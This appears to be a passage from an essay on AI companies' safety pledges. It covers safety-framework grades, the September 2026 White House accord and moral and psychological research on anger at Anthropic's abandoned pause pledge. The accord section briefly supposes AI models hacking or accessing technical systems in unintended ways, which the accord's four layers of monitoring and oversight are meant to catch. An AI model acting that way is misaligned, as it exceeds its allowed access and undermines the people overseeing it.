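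The grades can't show which companies broke an obligation. Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F for their safety frameworks, and Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D-. None of the four had published a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai had agreed at Seoul to publish one, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the commitments there. On the promise view, Mistral and Z.ai failed to do something they had agreed to do. If safety measures are owed with or without a promise, all four may be equally at fault. A grade for the quality of a framework fits this second view much better than the promise view.

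Anthropic earned a B-, the best mark for safety frameworks, in the same index that criticised it for abandoning its pause pledge. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute kept their individual marks private, so outsiders can't tell how much the retreat lowered the grade. Nor does a high grade show that a company kept its word, since it can have the best policy in the industry after breaking a commitment in its previous one.

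### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a new set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and explain that Trump uses the last two words for AI in general. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, the one-page document sets out four layers of control:

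- Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, so that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- A team inside the company should check that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator should assess them independently.
- An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and oversee the work.

None of the four requires a company to delay a model. Some also require little that is new. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies were already taking some of these steps or had pledged to.

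Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson, quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, described it as "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry". Both can be right, since a company can be free not to make a promise and still be bound by it once made. The accord also avoids some of the trouble with Anthropic's pledge. The companies' leaders signed it, so nobody can say that an employee made the commitment without authority, and the president signed it too, so somebody accepted it. Presumably he could also release the companies from it, which gives everyone else less assurance that they will keep it.

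The accord has no penalties so far. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement, but Rugaber and colleagues quote the signatories as writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The accord also applies the same terms to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as to companies that mainly build models. Wang and colleagues had advised against this after studying the 2023 commitments, and had also asked for precise wording and public proof.

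The companies have since become more precise about dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The public should be able to find out in the new year whether each company has an auditor. The auditor's findings will go to the company's board, and the four steps don't require anyone to publish them.

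## What anger, betrayal and disappointment show

If a company abandons the September accord, it will face no fine, but many people will probably be angry. Many were angry when Anthropic removed its pause pledge, although it broke no law and announced the change openly. Zvi collected many of the reactions. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, mocked the company as saying "You can trust that we'll keep all our safety promises" in 2024 and "Nvm" (never mind) in 2026. Critics like Tegmark react as though Anthropic did something wrong. Their anger may be evidence that it did, but people are sometimes angry without good reason.

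### Resentment and indignation

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson points out that someone treading on your hand by accident may hurt as much as someone doing it out of contempt, but you will properly resent it only if they did it out of contempt. Strawson thinks resentment responds to the ill will or indifference behind an act. People who see someone else treated this way feel indignation, and the person who did it may feel guilt. Strawson calls these feelings reactive attitudes.

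Anger, betrayal and disappointment don't depend on the law. If a friend forgets to collect you from hospital, you can be annoyed even though they broke no law.

Darwall argues that resentment also contains a demand. If you resent your friend, you treat the lift as something you were entitled to, and your friend as answerable to you for it. Someone who is indignant with Anthropic treats the pause as something people were entitled to demand, and so has a normative expectation in Ferry's sense. The indignation is misplaced if Anthropic didn't do what the critic thinks it did, or if nobody was entitled to demand a pause. A driver who is furious at being overtaken makes the second mistake, because nobody owed him his place in the traffic.

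### Disappointment and lower forecasts

A woman may be disappointed when her brother gives up medicine to sell cars. He has fallen short of an ideal she had for him, but she needn't think he owed it to her to become a doctor. If Anthropic's pledge went beyond duty, this kind of disappointment would be a fitting response to losing it, but resentment would not.

People don't always use "disappointed" so carefully. A head teacher who tells a pupil "I'm not angry, just disappointed" is usually blaming the pupil.

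Someone can also respond only by changing what they expect. A gardener who loses her seedlings to a late frost will plant later next year, but she has no complaint against the frost. People sometimes treat each other similarly. Strawson describes an "objective attitude", in which you see a person as someone to manage or predict rather than argue with or resent. He thinks people take it towards very young children, for example, and sometimes towards ordinary adults when they want a rest from the strain of dealing with them.

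### Betrayed trust

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. People who set their clocks by Kant's daily walk relied on him. They would have been disappointed if he had set out late, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. Baier thinks people who trust someone also count on that person's goodwill, which is why they can feel betrayed.

It is hard to say whether a company has goodwill. Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) gives an account that is easier to apply, because it replaces goodwill with commitment. In her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to keep it. To distrust them is to believe they have the commitment without relying on them to keep it. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and you get used to eating the leftovers.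 One day she is hungry and finishes it all. You relied on her for food, but she never took on a commitment to feed you, so she hasn't betrayed your trust.

People who feel betrayed by Anthropic assume that it made a commitment, which its defenders deny, so the feeling can't settle the dispute by itself. But if many careful readers independently took the policy to be a commitment, that is some evidence of what its words conveyed.

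### How people responded to Anthropic

| Who | Response | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| aysja, Habryka and Zvi | Anthropic broke its promises | Indignation, or resentment in anyone who had counted on the pledge |
| A reader of Zvi's post | Would rather expect little than count on the pledge "and be devastated" | Betrayed trust |
| Yudkowsky | "I ask only that you update" | A lowered forecast, at first sight |
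| Thomas | Grief for the first version, and regret about what staff had said | A sense of loss, and something like guilt |
| Williams and Freund | "Rather negative" at first, then more positive | An assessment of the new policy |

Yudkowsky's response is hard to classify. He had never believed in the policy, so he had no trust for Anthropic to betray, and he asked people only to revise their expectations. But he also wrote that whenever AI companies promise an expensive safety measure, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". He allowed one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell to Google with an ethics board. To accuse the companies of reneging is to treat them as having made commitments. On Hawley's account, Yudkowsky therefore distrusts them, because he thinks they have commitments and doesn't count on them to keep any.

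A reader of Zvi's post asked where Yudkowsky had said in advance that Anthropic's policy was empty. The question is fair, because a forecaster deserves credit only for forecasts made beforehand.

Others had also expected the change and were calmer about it. McInnis wrote that the weakening of the policy was already "priced in" and that admitting it was better than lying. He was angry instead that Anthropic hadn't campaigned for a pause, which is a separate demand.

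Thomas can grieve for the first version of the policy without thinking anyone did wrong by replacing it, as people grieve for an old cinema that closed because it was losing money. But he also regrets how he and other employees had talked about that version. His regret is better evidence of a fault than an outsider's anger, because he works for Anthropic and had good reason to reach a kinder conclusion. Karnofsky also said he was sad and disappointed, but about how little interest there was in strong regulation, not about anything the company had done.

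Williams and Freund became more positive about the change after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, as people do when they judge a policy by its likely effects. Someone who had been promised something would have less reason to change their mind. A customer whose builder never installed the promised kitchen still has a complaint, even if the builder did the bathroom well. But the person promised something should take the old escape clause into account, because it affects what Anthropic had promised.

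They also report that other people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. They understand why, and think the company can regain that trust only by following its new policy.

### Duties and consequences

The commentator 1a3orn noticed that critics spoke of duties and defenders spoke of consequences. Strawson's account helps explain why. Resentment and indignation are reactions to what someone has done, so it makes sense that angry people talk about duties. Defenders were mostly asking what Anthropic should do next. The AI researcher known as davidad, for example, thought voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, but that by 2026 racing gave most people alive the best chance of a good outcome. Someone could agree with him and still think Anthropic had broken its word.

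The pattern has exceptions on both sides. Zvi, a critic, worried about consequences, such as other companies becoming less willing to bear the cost of safety. Thomas, a defender, thought there was a fairly strong case that a virtuous person would not impose a real risk of extinction on the planet.

Habryka said that the good effects of holding promise-breakers to account weren't hard to explain, but that most people grasp why it matters without an explanation. Strawson would probably go further, since he criticised philosophers who justified blame and punishment only by their usefulness. He thought they left out the attitudes that blame expresses. If critics were angry with Anthropic only to influence the next company, they would be managing Anthropic rather than holding it responsible.

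### Experiments on keeping promises

Economists have tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they don't want to let down someone who expects them to keep it. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated the two motives in an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs of students exchanged short messages, and then a computer picked one student from each pair to make a choice. That student could take €14 and leave the other with nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave the other €12 five times out of six. Most students had promised in their messages to roll.

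After the students exchanged messages, Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner, but the new partners didn't know they had been switched. They therefore expected about as much as students whose partner had stayed the same, and the deciders realised this.

Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time for the person they had promised. When they had a new partner who had received someone else's promise, they rolled 54 per cent of the time, about as often as deciders who had promised nothing. They seemed to care more about keeping their own word than about meeting expectations. This fits better with the view that a promise gives a particular person a claim than with the view that it binds because of the expectations it raises.

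But the result may depend on whether both players can send messages. In a later experiment in Rome with 226 students, only one player could. Students who had made a promise rolled 74 per cent of the time for their own partner and 70 per cent for a new partner who had received someone else's promise, a difference that could easily be chance. They rolled 59 per cent of the time for a new partner who had received no promise, so expectations did seem to matter here. A company that publishes a safety policy is more like the student sending a one-way message than like the pairs in Jena, who could reach an agreement.

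In another set of experiments, reported in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, participants who kept costly promises mostly said they did so because people ought to keep their word. The researchers couldn't rule out that guilt about disappointing others also motivated participants, and they cite later work that found both motives.

These experiments are less useful for deciding what counts as a promise. The assistant who sorted the messages for Vanberg put promises and statements of intent in the same category. That is reasonable for two students with a minute to chat, but Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree mainly about whether its pledge was a promise or a statement of intent.

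### Why a company that pledged may get more blame

One of Zvi's readers was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety". The description is unfair to OpenAI, which has made pledges of its own and faced plenty of anger over them. But the comparison still raises a real puzzle, because a company that pledges to pause and later withdraws the pledge may have done more for safety than one that never pledged anything, yet it can get more blame.

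This is partly because people can blame someone more for one act without thinking them worse overall. You would be angrier with a friend who forgot to collect you from hospital than with the hundreds of drivers who passed you at the bus stop, but you might still think your friend is kinder than most of them.

Psychologists have found a similar effect with hypocrisy. Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale ran five studies, published in 2017 as *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*. In the first, 619 people read stories about possible misconduct, such as a runner taking banned drugs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, people thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved. In the third study, a character downloaded music illegally after condemning the practice,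 denying that she did it, or saying nothing. People rated the hypocrite lowest, at about 32 on average, compared with 36 for the liar and 45 for the silent character. In a replication with 338 people, participants again rated the hypocrite and the liar much lower than the silent character, but the ratings for the hypocrite and the liar didn't reliably differ.

Jordan and her colleagues think people dislike hypocrites for taking credit they haven't earned. In their fourth study, characters who condemned an act but admitted they sometimes did it came off no worse than characters who did it and said nothing, but admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help.

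If people judge companies the same way, Anthropic could have avoided the extra blame by saying prominently in 2023 that it might drop the pledge if rivals didn't follow. Its admission in 2026 came after it had received credit for the pledge for more than two years. Its frankness about other problems, such as the gap in its classifiers, would do little to make up for dropping the pledge.

How surprising a reversal is also seems to matter. Researchers writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, report that people seem more hypocritical when they go against a view they stated confidently, and less so when others could see the change coming. That may be why Hubinger's very confident comment from 2023 drew so much criticism, and why people who had expected the reversal were calmer.

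In *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, Jordan and Sommers (2022) conclude from the research that people sometimes, but not always, judge hypocrites more harshly than other wrongdoers.

### Whether blame discourages pledging

If companies fare worse for breaking a pledge than for never making one, a cautious company may decide to say nothing, or to pledge less, as Karnofsky says he would have done.

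But people may also judge companies more harshly for being honest about their limits. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, compared people who said "It is never okay to lie" with people who said "It is sometimes okay to lie". Both then told the same lies. Across six studies with 3,545 participants, the second group was often judged more harshly, although their words matched their behaviour and most participants privately agreed with them. In five of the studies, the gap in moral ratings was between a third and seven-tenths of a standard deviation, a moderate difference. Participants took the absolute statement as a sign that the speaker would be more honest in future, even after seeing them lie. People who said that lying is sometimes acceptable were also rated worse than people who took no position.

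This is a problem for the advice that companies should make plainly conditional pledges. "We will pause if our rivals do" is more honest than "we will pause", but it may win less trust than an absolute pledge that the company later breaks. If so, companies have a reason to overpromise, and anger at broken promises is one of the few deterrents.

However, Huppert and colleagues studied individuals and lying. Someone who says that lying is sometimes fine seems to have lower standards. People may more easily forgive a company for making a conditional pledge, since it can explain that pausing alone might do no good.

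Hawley's later book, *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), suggests that some caution about pledging is good, because she thinks trustworthy people avoid commitments they can't meet. A plumber who turns down a job because she is fully booked is more trustworthy than one who accepts every job and misses half of them. But a company may also decline to pledge because it doesn't care about safety, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason it has. The remedy is to ask more of companies that pledge nothing. If they owe certain safety measures even without a pledge, people have grounds to be angry with them too.

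### When reactions are mistaken

The anger at Anthropic is good evidence that many people understood its pledge as binding, but they may have misunderstood it. Most of the people Zvi quotes follow AI closely, and many had argued about the policy for years, so they aren't a fair sample of its readers, though they know the text better than most.

People can also react strongly when nobody is at fault. A driver who hits a child who ran into the road may feel terrible guilt for years, even if no driver could have stopped in time.

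People's sympathies also affect their reactions. Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025), in *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, showed 706 Americans social media posts about politicians who had harmed the climate, for instance by using private jets. On average, participants rated the acceptability of this conduct at 3.49 when the politician had said nothing about the environment and 2.83 when the politician had preached green principles. They also reported more anger, frustration and worry when the politician had preached those principles. But strong supporters of climate policies were more forgiving of the hypocrisy, and people were easier on politicians from their own side. Reading about hypocrisy made no difference to how much participants chose to give to an environmental charity.

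If AI safety worked the same way, people who share Anthropic's worries would have been the most forgiving. Some were, but many of its harshest critics share those worries too. These critics were also the people its staff had talked to and hoped to reassure, so they may have been angry because they thought the pledge was made partly to them.

A lack of anger is no more reliable as evidence. Most people a dangerous model could harm have never heard of Anthropic's policy, so they can't resent the company for changing it. If the company's models need the stricter safeguards to be safe, these people have a complaint whether or not they ever resent the change.
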